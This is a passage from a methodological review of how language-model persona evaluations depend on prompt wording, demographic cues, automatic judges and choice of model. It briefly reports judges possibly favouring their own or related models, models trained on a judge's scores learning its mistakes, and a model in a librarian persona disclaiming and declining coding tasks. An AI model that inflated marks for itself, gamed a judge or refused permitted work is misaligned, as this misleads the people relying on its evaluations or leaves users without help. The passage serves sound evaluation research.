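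These are standard deviations of whole trait scores, and they exceed the 0.3 that Tosato and colleagues treat as a sign of instability in single questions. The settings were also more varied, since they included translations into Arabic and Korean. Still, much of the disagreement is about what counts as stable. Gupta and colleagues called a questionnaire unreliable if two equivalent prompts gave significantly different scores, and with enough questions even a trivial difference becomes significant. Huang and colleagues called it reliable if scores varied less between prompts than between people. That is a lenient standard, because a test could hardly tell one person from another if rewording it changed each person's score as much as scores differ between people.

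GPT-4-Turbo didn't clearly meet even this standard. Its standard deviations ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 and exceeded the human figures on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Huang and colleagues still list it among the models with stable responses because its scores cluster in one region of the possible range.

Huang and colleagues attribute the conflict with Gupta and colleagues' results to the earlier team's picking the most common answer out of 5 or 10. But Gupta and colleagues mention that procedure only as an alternative to the near-zero temperature they actually used. The conflict more likely arises because Huang and colleagues average the effect of each instruction over 500 settings, which mix both option orders and all five label styles. In these averages, no instruction differed from the other four by more than 0.14. Format effects that push in opposite directions cancel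 in such an average, but not when an evaluator uses one instruction with one format.

The phrasing of the questions had a larger effect. Based on the differences reported for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average extraversion score was about 0.44 points higher with one paraphrased set of questions than with another. Each average covers 500 settings and eight extraversion questions, so averaging didn't remove the effect of phrasing. Telling the same model to be "a person full of energy and positive emotions" raised its extraversion score by only 0.21. Telling it to be reserved lowered the score by 1.71, which is too much for paraphrasing to explain.

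Testing every combination of choices can also expose problems that changing one choice at a time would miss. In 77 of the 2,500 settings, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores lay far from the rest. The team links these outliers to numerals as option labels, a scale that ran from agreement to disagreement, and questions in Arabic or Chinese. Only 50 of the settings have all three features, so at least 27 of the outliers lacked at least one. An evaluator who started from English with lettered options and changed one setting at a time would never have tested the three together.

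Question order mattered little in this study. On a subset of 100 settings, average scores barely differed between the original order, one fixed shuffle and 100 random shuffles. Scores also varied about as much with a fixed order as with random ones, so order added little to the variation from the other choices. PERSIST found more sensitivity to order in other models. Those models answered one question at a time with their earlier answers in view, while GPT-3.5-Turbo received 17 to 27 questions at once.

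### Rewording the persona prompt

Unlike the researchers in all of these experiments, who reworded only the questionnaire, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) reworded the persona prompt in *Stable Personas*. They asked seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Each persona had three versions meant to be equivalent. One described the symptoms with frequency words, another rated them on a 7-point scale, and the third rephrased and reordered the description. Each model answered a symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36, 50 times per condition at the provider's default settings.

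The team attributed 92.3% of the variation in scores to the assigned symptom level, 0.5% to the version of the prompt and 0.3% to the model. The remaining 6.8% had no identified source. On these figures, the wording of the persona prompt has little effect on the scores.

The averages for the separate personas give a different picture:

| Persona | Words of frequency | Rephrased | 7-point ratings |
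|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 21.1 | 19.3 | 15.1 |
| High | 28.2 | 28.6 | 30.1 |

With no persona, the models averaged 14.7, so the moderate persona changed the score by 6.4 points with one wording and 0.4 with another. A researcher who had only the version with ratings might have concluded that models can't portray moderate symptoms, or that they portray them by default. Sampling noise can't explain the 6-point gap, since each average covers about 350 conversations and the standard deviation within each version was at most 3.55.

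Two features of the analysis make the prompt's share so small. First, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues assumed that each version of the prompt shifts every persona's score by the same amount. The ratings lowered the moderate persona's score and raised the high one's, so the average shift is small and the rest is counted as unexplained variation. Second, the percentages depend on which personas the team compared. Scores ran from about 1 for the low persona to 29 for the high one, and almost any other effect looks small next to a 28-point difference. The experiment gives good reason to trust that a model will report more symptoms as a "high" persona than as a "low" one, whatever the wording, but much less reason to trust the moderate persona's exact score.

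### Comparing personas with paraphrases

If rewording a prompt changes the score, some of the difference between two personas may come from the wording of their prompts. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, controlled for this. They gave seven models 162 personas, such as "engineer", "gay person" and "Fidel Castro", in the form "You are a…". They also gave the models 30 control personas, consisting of "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases written by GPT-4. Differences among the control personas should come only from wording, so a difference between other personas has to be larger than those to be evidence of a persona effect.

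Suppose the 30 control prompts average a refusal rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A persona with a refusal rate of 14% is 1.3 standard deviations above the average. If the control rates are roughly normal, about one paraphrase in five would be at least that far from the average, so the persona may have had no effect. If the persona's refusal rate were 25%, rewording would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

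The models, all run at temperature 0, answered questions on common misconceptions, general knowledge and social bias, filled in an attitude questionnaire and rated offensive tweets. In every task, results varied more across the 162 personas than across the controls. On the misconception questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38.6 percentage points higher with its best persona, "asexual person", than with its worst, "person with fascism ideology". The controls mostly stayed close to the score with no persona, so this difference was far larger than any that rewording produced.

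The attitude questionnaire shows why the control is necessary. Across 49 combinations of seven attitudes and seven models, the personas differed significantly from one another in 44, and the control prompts, which all mean the same thing, differed significantly in 35. A significance test among personas would therefore very often come out positive even if the personas had no effect beyond their wording. The researchers averaged over 31 phrasings of each question, so these differences came from the persona text.

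The comparison changed the conclusion about refusals for some models. Luz de Araujo and Roth sorted the personas into 12 categories and checked whether refusal rates varied more within each category than among the controls. All 12 categories passed this test for one of the Mistral models, but only four did for GPT-4, and sexuality was not among them. On the attitude questionnaire, GPT-4 refused three times as often with the persona of a "homosexual person" as with that of a "gay person". A study that used only one of those terms could have reported a refusal rate for gay personas that was due to the choice of word.

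That example also points to a gap in the design. The control has 30 wordings, but each persona has only one. If both kinds of prompt vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between a persona with k wordings and the average of 30 controls has a standard error of

σ × √(1/k + 1/30).

With the 3 points from the earlier example, that is 3.0 points for one wording and 1.4 for five. The true figure may be higher, because "helpful assistant" describes what these models already do and rewording it may change little. The Voldemort prompts in Personascope, by contrast, produced very different amounts of drift. Paraphrasing the unusual persona itself would be a stricter control than paraphrasing a default one.

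Anyone who borrows the method should also compare standard deviations rather than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because that gap tends to grow with the number of prompts. If all the scores come from the same normal distribution, the gap is on average about 30% wider with 162 prompts than with 30.

### Different cues for the same persona

Evaluators can also convey a persona without stating it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race, to find out whether models treat people differently by these attributes. The persona belongs to the user, and the model is not asked to play anyone. Four of the methods stated the attribute outright or gave a typical name, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two put an earlier conversation before the question, taken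 either from real people with the attribute or from a language model that imitated them. Seven models answered 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice, and produced more than 10 million responses.

The results from different cues correlated at .91 to .96, which sounds like near-perfect agreement. But the questions themselves differ enormously. A model will recommend a doctor for chest pain and not for a paper cut whichever cue it sees, and this alone pushes the correlation up. The purpose of the study was to compare groups of users, and there the cues disagreed. The team made 24 comparisons for each cue, one for every combination of task and attribute, and counted how many showed a significant difference between groups:

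| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Attribute stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

A researcher could thus find almost no bias or bias nearly everywhere, depending on the cue, and the direction of the bias could change too. In one task, the model judged who was at fault in personal conflicts that users had described on a forum. When an earlier conversation conveyed the user's race, the model tended to agree with the forum's verdict less often for White users and more often for Black users. When the user stated their race, the pattern reversed. Older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only if the prompt mentioned their age.

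These cues differ in meaning, so averaging over them would not give a better estimate of a single quantity. A name only hints at someone's gender, and some names give no hint. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may interpret an explicit statement as a request to take the attribute into account, since people usually have a reason for mentioning their race. If so, the 20 of 24 result holds for users who state their attributes but is a poor guide to how models treat other users. The team considers real conversations the most natural cue.

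Similar differences appear when the model itself plays a member of a group. Weeber and colleagues cite an experiment by Lutz and colleagues (2025) in which the type of prompt had a large effect on how stereotyped the answers were and how well they matched human survey responses. They also cite Giorgi and colleagues (2024), who found that stating a group outright moved a model's opinions towards that group's views more than using a name typical of the group did. A survey simulation that relies on names may therefore understate how far a model can take on a group's opinions, while one that states the group may produce more of a caricature.

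## The automatic judge

When a persona evaluation uses free text, the score depends on the judge as well as the model. In MirrorBench, changing the judge moved one model's score far more than changing the seed did.

Let y(r, j, k) be the k-th mark that judge j gives to one fixed response r. The mark has four parts:

y(r, j, k) = q(r) + c + o(j) + e(r, j, k).

Here q(r) is the mark the response deserves under the rubric. The other three parts are errors, and each needs a different check. The random error e varies when the same judge marks the same response again. The judge offset o(j) is how much higher or lower judge j marks, on average, than the other judges. The shared bias c is the same for all judges, as it would be if every model gave extra marks to fluent prose.

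| Error | Repeating one judge | Comparing several judges | Comparing with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Reveals it | Mixes it with other differences between judges | Mixes it with human error |
| Judge offset | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it if people use the scale as intended |
| Shared bias | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it unless people have the same bias |

Judges can also weigh qualities differently. One judge may mark down theatrical language, which lowers Darth Vader's scores but not Marie Curie's. In a panel, the judges will then disagree about which responses are better, and adding a constant to one judge's scores cannot correct this.

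### Repeating the same judgement

The method of repeating a judgement while changing only the seed goes back to *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024). The study asked three small models, all under 10 billion parameters, to choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions on reasoning, reading comprehension and open-ended conversation. Each model judged every question 100 times, with the answers always in the same order.

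To summarise the results, they used McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing. It treats each repetition as if it were one question on a test. The i-th repetition depends on an underlying judgement with strength λᵢ, called its loading, and also contains error with variance θᵢ. If the errors are unrelated,

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ).

Omega is the share of the variance in the combined result that comes from the underlying judgement. With four repetitions, each with a loading of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.36, omega is 10.24 / 11.68, or 0.88, while a single repetition has a reliability of 0.64. Omega describes all the repetitions together and rises with their number.

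Above temperature 0, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 across the judges and benchmarks, where 0.7 is acceptable by a common rule of thumb. Lowering the temperature made one judge more consistent but made another slightly less consistent on the reasoning questions. At temperature 0, omega was exactly 1 for every judge because each repetition produced the same choice. This doesn't show that the choices were correct, since a judge that always picked the worst answer would also score 1.

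The exact values are hard to interpret. If all repetitions have equal loadings, an omega of 0.70 over 100 repetitions implies that a single judgement has a reliability of about 0.02, which makes it almost random. Yet on the reasoning questions, the three judges typically agreed 43% of the time, and random picks from five answers would agree at most 20% of the time. This mismatch may arise because omega is meant for quantities, whereas the letters A to E have no natural order. The design is more useful than the numbers, and it works as well with marks from 1 to 5.

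A persona evaluator who copies the design has to keep the responses fixed, because generating new ones for each repetition would mix the judge's random error with the tested model's variation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the responses fixed in *From Facts to Insights*, a study of memory in role-playing agents. They had GPT-5.1 mark each response three times on qualities such as consistency with the character, then averaged the marks. Averaging reduces GPT-5.1's random error but not its offset.

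### Harsher and kinder judges

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) measured random error and disagreement between judges on the same scale. The benchmark tests models for use in German public administration and involves no personas. For each of several measures, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 outputs ten times, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 each scored 200 outputs.

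When GPT-4o Mini marked a typical output ten times, its marks had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Across the three judges, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. Dalerci and colleagues describe the variance between judges as two to four times larger, but that ratio applies to the standard deviations. The variances differ by a factor of about 5 to 17.

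Part of the disagreement was a consistent difference in strictness. On faithfulness, which is how closely an output keeps to its source, Mistral-Large-3's scores averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's averaged 0.823. GPT-4o Mini was the harshest judge on 90% of the outputs. It marked an answer down unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Averaging ten repetitions would reduce GPT-4o Mini's random error on one output from 0.043 to about 0.014, but the 0.075 gap between the two judges' averages would remain.

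Subtracting each judge's offset would leave much of the disagreement between judges in place. If the judges differed only in harshness, they would rank the outputs in the same order and their rank correlations would be close to 1, but the average correlations were between 0.43 and 0.68.

Persona scores show similar differences. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts a model into a simulated social scene, such as a nervous dancer's visit to a barber, where other models play the supporting roles. Judges mark the whole scene from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. As a check, the team had six judges mark three scenes from each of four models.

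| Judge | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 3.2 | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.46 | 4.49 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Phi-4 | 3.96 | 3.98 | 4.08 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | 3.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.17 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.33 | 3.46 | 3.92 | 3.88 | 3.65 |

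If a developer released only models that scored at least 4, all four would pass with DeepSeek-R1 as judge and none would pass with Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-R1 also hardly distinguishes the four models, with averages within 0.04 points of one another, while GPT-4o's averages span 0.88 points.

In Shi and colleagues' figures, GPT-4.1 ranks first with two of the six judges and last or joint last with two others, yet they conclude that no model's rank changes dramatically with the judge. Three scenes per model are too few to tell whether these reversals are more than noise.

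A constant offset in a judge's scores distorts a persona effect less than a persona score. If the same judge scores the responses with and without the persona, its offset appears in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But the offset is not always constant. In Personascope, changing the judge also narrowed the gap in drift between the most and least villainous versions of Voldemort.

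### Self-preference

An offset can also depend on which model wrote the response. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to mark its own outputs, or those of closely related models, higher than other judges would. To detect it, the evaluator has to check whether the judge favours its own outputs more than other judges do, because those outputs may deserve a high mark.

The PersonaArena figures allow a rough version of this check. The four judges from neither Qwen's developer nor OpenAI marked Qwen3-32B an average of 0.06 higher than GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B marked itself 0.04 higher than GPT-4.1, so it showed no sign of self-preference. GPT-4o marked GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, 0.29 higher than Qwen3-32B, which is 0.35 more favourable to GPT-4.1 than the outside judges' average. GPT-4o may favour a related model, or it may have detected real strengths that the other judges missed. With six scenes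 in the comparison, the difference could also be chance. Mistral Small and Phi-4 each gave its own scenes the joint lowest mark it awarded.

Dalerci and colleagues tested for self-preference more formally and found no significant evidence of it in any of their three judges. All three gave Mistral-Large-3's outputs the highest marks for factual correctness, so the high marks Mistral gave its own outputs were probably deserved. The test could have missed a moderate bias, because it included only 40 outputs from each judge's own model for each measure. If marks have a standard deviation of 0.3, a comparison of 40 outputs with 160 others would miss a true bias of 0.1 about half the time.

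Self-preference matters most when an evaluation ranks different models. When it compares one model with and without a persona, the same model wrote both sets of responses, so much of the bias should cancel.

Training a model on a judge's scores and then testing it with the same judge creates a related problem, because the model can learn whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 both to reward their memory model during training and to evaluate it afterward. They report that comparisons with other judges and with human ratings showed no bias from this.

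Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on scenes that scored well in PersonaArena. The fine-tuned model then beat GPT-4.1 in PersonaArena. In PersonaGym, which has its own questions and scoring, it improved from 3.66 to 4.09 but stayed behind GPT-4.1 at 4.28. On a third benchmark, where an OpenAI model was the judge, it finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 37.1% against 34.3%. Much of the improvement was therefore real, but whether the model beats GPT-4.1 depends on the benchmark.

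### Testing judges on known mismatches

Comparing judges with one another can't show which of them is right. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested judges on responses constructed to match or not match a persona. In the easy set, each response expresses one pole of a personality trait, and the mismatched persona has the opposite pole. For instance, an enthusiastic reply about starting a new creative project is paired once with a very open-minded persona and once with a closed-minded one. In the hard set, the mismatched persona has a different trait, such as an agreeable persona paired with a reply written for an extravert. A third set uses characters such as Pinocchio.

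The judges rated each response from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the persona. The table shows how often they rated the matching response above the mismatched one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. For comparison, three people also rated 50 groups sampled from each set.

| Judge | Opposite traits (easy) | Different traits (hard) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.6% | 90.5% | 96.9% |
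| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 78.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.4% | 77.0% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.6% | 67.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 85.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70.9% | 58.3% | 73.3% |
| Mistral | 64.2% | 57.5% | 81.2% |

A study that used only Llama 3.1 to judge near misses would do little better than guessing. The stronger judges did much better, but every model did worse than people on the hard set. Li and colleagues report that direct judges often gave high marks to replies that suited the conversation but not the persona. If several judges share this leniency, a panel of them would agree on the inflated marks.

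The answer key for the hard set is open to question, because a warm reply written for an agreeable character may also suit an extravert. The human raters agreed only moderately on this set, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings.

Li and colleagues also changed the rubric from 5 to 7 points, which shifted the results noticeably across the datasets and judges. Tied marks are one likely reason. On the easy set, Llama 3.1 got 70.9% with half credit for ties and 55.2% with none, which means it tied on about 31% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 tied on only 3%. A 7-point scale gives a judge more room to separate responses it would otherwise mark the same, but also more room for random error. The team also repeated the hard set with Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral at temperatures from 0.2 to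 1.0, with three runs at each setting, and temperature affected the results too.

PRISM, the alternative that Li and colleagues propose, prompts the judge model separately about the response's goals, its attitude to the other speaker and its style. It then uses the probability that the model assigns to the label for "matches the persona" as the score, instead of a whole number, so ties are rare. Under strict scoring on the hard set, a judge gets credit only if it scores the match above every mismatch in the group. PRISM with Qwen2.5 reached 68.2% on this measure, and GPT-5.4's best result was 46.6%. With half credit for ties, the figures are 80.9% and 79.1%, so most of PRISM's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from breaking ties.

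PRISM improved the weaker judges even when ties counted as half credit. Qwen2.5 rose from 71.7% to 80.9% and Llama 3.1 from 58.3% to 75.9%. The gap between the best and worst of the three open models shrank from 14 to 9 points, so the choice among them mattered less.

### Whether panels help

PersonaArena normally averages the scores from a panel of three judges: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2. If the scores differ too much, each judge provides its reasons and evidence, and GPT-4o Mini sets the final score. To validate the panel, the team had at least three graduate students rate each scene and correlated their average ratings with the automatic scores.

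| Judge | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Panel | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 0.669 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 alone | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 0.330 |

Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that panels are more reliable and say the panel agreed better with people on all eight qualities. Their figures don't support the second claim, since Qwen3-32B alone did better than the panel on four of the eight. On interaction richness, it scored 0.768 and the panel 0.631.

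The overall difference of 0.014 is also too small to show that the panel is better. If people had rated 180 scenes, one for each pairing of the 18 models and ten personas in a run, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.024, even with a correlation of 0.9 between the panel's scores and Qwen's. Distinguishing a true difference this small from zero would take roughly 2,000 rated scenes.

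The panel looks much better for an evaluator who has no human ratings and doesn't know which judge is best. Picking one of the three at random would give an average correlation of 0.49, with a one-in-three chance of picking DeepSeek-R1. The panel avoids that risk at three times the cost or more. An evaluator with human ratings could use them to choose a judge, ideally checking the choice on new scenes, because the best judge's score on one sample is probably inflated a little by luck.

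Error in the human ratings also limits these correlations. If PersonaArena's raters agreed as well as those on Li and colleagues' hard set, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.80. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only √0.80, or about 0.89, which is still well above the panel's 0.683.

A panel's results can depend on which models are on it. The original panel ranked four retested models in the order GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small and Phi-4. A panel of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B ranked Qwen3-32B last, even though it was one of the judges. Qwen3-32B also came last when the only change to the original panel was replacing the model that settles disputes with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

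Shi and colleagues describe the order as stable in both experiments, and GPT-4.1 did stay first throughout. But the order of Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small was never settled, because Qwen3-32B's original lead was only 0.012, less than the usual variation between PersonaArena runs.

### What agreement can mean

Studies often defend a judge by reporting that a second judge agreed with it. How strong that defence is depends on how the study defines agreement. One definition is the difference between the two judges' average scores, as a percentage of the scale. In this invented example, three judges score five role-playing models from 1 to 5.

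| Model | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Average | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.00 |

Judges A and B rank the models in opposite orders, even though their average scores differ by only 0.02. That is 0.4% of the maximum mark, so a report could claim 99.6% agreement. Judges A and C have only 84% agreement by the same definition, but they rank the models identically. C can therefore replace A for choosing the best model, whereas B would choose the model A ranks last. B is still the better substitute for estimating the average score.

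Percentage agreement on categories can also mislead when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two judges each label 4% of responses as harmful at random. Both will label about 92% of the responses harmless, so they will agree about 92% of the time without having detected anything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about zero.

A judge that is always 0.8 harsher than another still correlates with it perfectly, as A and C do, because correlations don't measure offsets. Krippendorff's alpha counts both offsets and differences in order as disagreement, so reporting it alongside a rank correlation helps to separate the two. If alpha is low and the rank correlation is high, the judges mainly use different scales. In MÖVE, both were low and nearly equal for most measures, so Dalerci and colleagues could tell that the judges disagreed about the outputs themselves.

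### High reliability and wrong decisions

Even a well-chosen coefficient can look reassuring when the decisions based on it are poor. Reliability is usually defined as

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error),

so it depends on how different the models are, as well as on the judge. Suppose the true scores of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the judge's error for each model has a standard deviation of 0.2. The reliability is 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94, which most textbooks would call excellent.

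If a developer uses this judge to choose between two models whose true scores differ by 0.1, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28. If errors are roughly normal, the worse model will score higher about 36% of the time. The reliability was high because the group included some very bad models, so it is a poor guide to how well the judge can choose between two good ones. In a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same judge would have a reliability of 0.20.

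Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found a similar pattern. At every temperature above 0, all three of their judges were less consistent on the reading questions than on the reasoning questions, although the reading questions were easier to answer. For most reading questions, all five answers were correct, so the judges had little basis for choosing a best one.

Shared bias and offsets don't lower the coefficient, because any consistent error counts as part of the "true" score. Taking 0.8 off every mark would leave the reliability at 0.94 but could push every model below a pass mark.

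### When one judge is enough

The case for a single judge is strongest when the rubric covers something definite. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used three small models as judges, and these had struggled to pick the best of five answers. When the same judges were given factual questions with the correct answers and asked only whether a model's response was right, all three rated about 4% of the responses as right (3.95% to 3.96%), and omega rose to 0.99.

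Some persona questions are nearly as definite, such as whether a response claims to be Lord Voldemort. Personascope's depth scores barely changed with a second judge. For broad contrasts between personality traits, one strong judge can come close to human judgment. GPT-5.4 rated the right persona above its opposite in 97% of Li and colleagues' easy pairs and rated the two equally in the rest.

On tasks like these, a panel would add cost and perhaps weaker judges. The money may be better spent on paying people to rate a sample of the responses, because human ratings can reveal a bias that the judges share, which a panel can't. But those ratings check the judge only on the kind of judgement that people rated. GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on opposite traits but fell to 78.9% when the mismatch involved a different trait, and validating it only on opposite traits would have missed that drop.

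## Changing the model under test

An evaluator can average over many seeds, wordings and judges and still have tested only one model. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve task performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without stating which one.

Whether a persona seems to help or hurt can depend on the model. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares models' accuracy without a persona and with ten personas, including a professor and a widowed woman. Averaged over the personas, Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 percentage points and GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5. Many of GPT-OSS's responses were empty, so a technical failure may explain part of its loss. Llama's gain ranged from 8.1 to 12.8 points across the personas, which suggests that most of it came from having any persona rather than a particular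 one.

### What one model can't show

The persona effect that an evaluator measures on model m from family f has four parts:

d(f, m) = μ + F(f) + M(m) + e.

Here μ is the average effect over all families, F(f) is how far family f departs from that average, M(m) is how far model m departs from its family, and e is the error from seeds, items and the other facets. Running more seeds shrinks part of e but can't separate μ from F(f) and M(m), because every run on the same model contains the same sum of the three.

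The usual estimate of the variance between n models is

s² = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1).

With one model, the average d̄ equals the only value, so the formula gives 0 / 0. The variation between models is then unknown and could be large. Suppose a persona raises one model's refusal rate by 20 points, and a thousand runs narrow the 95% interval to 19–21 points. The interval is correct for that model, but the runs don't measure the effect on any other model, which could be 0 or 40 points.

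Two models give an estimate, though a very poor one. If the effects are 10 and 20 points, the average is 15 with a standard error of 5. With so little data, the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, from about −49 to 79.

### A librarian who writes no code

Two models are still enough to refute a claim that a persona always has some effect. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same 12 programming tasks. Each model did every task five times without a persona and five times as each of three characters: a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian named Linnea. Linnea's description was several paragraphs long but did not mention programming or tell the model how to respond.

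As Linnea, Opus said in 55 of 60 responses, usually at the start, that it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve responses contained no code at all. The share of automated tests that its code passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. GPT-5.5 wrote no disclaimers and supplied code in all 59 responses that the length limit did not cut off. Its score barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95. Responses without code scored zero, so Opus's other 48 responses must have averaged about 0.84, and refusals account for roughly two thirds of its drop.

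The librarian result is exploratory, because Salomon and colleagues decided what to count as a disclaimer after reading the responses. They had instead preregistered a test of whether persona effects differ between the two models. On correctness, that test gave a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸, but it assumed that a persona has the same effect on every task. When they treated the 12 tasks as the independent units, the p-value rose to 0.116. The difference in output tokens barely passed their threshold in the same check, and it failed once they left out a task whose prompt had leaked hints about the hidden tests. The difference in visible length stayed strong, but they chose it as their main measure of length only after registering the plan.

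Chance is still an implausible explanation for the difference between the models. Opus gave disclaimers in 55 of 60 responses, including most of its responses on each of the 12 tasks, while the other model gave none in 59. We don't know whether a gardener or a nurse would refuse as often as the librarian, or whether other Claude models would behave like Opus. In Personascope, Claude Haiku 4.5 took on the role of Voldemort much less fully than GPT-4.1 did, so Claude models don't always follow personas more closely than OpenAI's.

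### Eight models on the same tasks

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight models from five families. They started with real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role and a task, such as asking it "as a data scientist" for code to detect sepsis. For each task, they wrote one request with the role and one without. Both requests included the same one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the four Qwen models in the study, then played the user for up to five turns. Each model took part in about 2,680 conversations, split between the two conditions.

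A program checked the constraints with fixed rules. Qwen3.5-397B judged most other qualities with checklists of three to seven yes-or-no questions. The questions were based on the request without the role, so both versions of a task had the same checklist. Each response got a score from 1 to 5 based on the share of questions it passed.

The table shows how much each score changed when the request included a persona. "No fabrication" means avoiding unsupported specifics such as invented citations, though nobody checked the claims against outside sources. "Expert depth" includes priorities and trade-offs, and "procedural fidelity" measures whether the model produced a complete, usable plan, program or document.

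| Model | Instruction following | No fabrication | Domain correctness | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Consistency across turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | −2.5 | +6.1 | +19.8 | +13.7 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | −1.6 | +6.6 | +18.5 | +12.5 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.1 | +0.1 | +8.0 | +19.6 | +12.5 | +5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | −0.7 | +9.1 | +19.3 | +16.1 | +7.6 |
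| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +0.9 | +4.5 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −1.0 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +10.5 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +3.8 | −4.8 |

The instruction-following column is in percentage points of accuracy. For the other columns, Ji and colleagues divided the change in marks by 5, although a scale from 1 to 5 spans only 4 marks. The largest Qwen model's gain of 16.1 points in procedural fidelity is therefore 0.80 of a mark, or 20% of the range.

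Only the fall in instruction following is large in every model. In one example, a user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) and banned commas. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it kept commas out of the pattern but added an explanation that contained four. Across all constraints, the odds of meeting one with a persona were about an eighth of the odds without a persona, and adjusting for response length made almost no difference.

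Length matters more for the gains. Personas made responses longer, especially those of the Qwen models. For Qwen, restricting the comparison to pairs of similar length reduced the gain in procedural fidelity from 0.69 to 0.23 of a mark. Part of the gap between Qwen and the other families may therefore come from differences in how much personas lengthen each model's responses.

The differences between models also depend on the scoring method. On the checklists, a persona raised Llama's expert depth by only 1 point. When the judge saw both responses side by side, it preferred Llama's persona version on expert depth 66% of the time, not far below the 69% to 76% for the Qwen and Gemini models. Ji and colleagues give these direct comparisons for six models but not for GPT-5.4 or Claude, so their results don't show whether Claude would still be the exception.

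### Four judges on one model's responses

The main judge was also one of the models under test, so Ji and colleagues had four judges score 200 of its response pairs. The responses and checklists stayed the same. The table gives the persona effect in points on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Quality | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fidelity | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
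| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| No fabrication | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Domain correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
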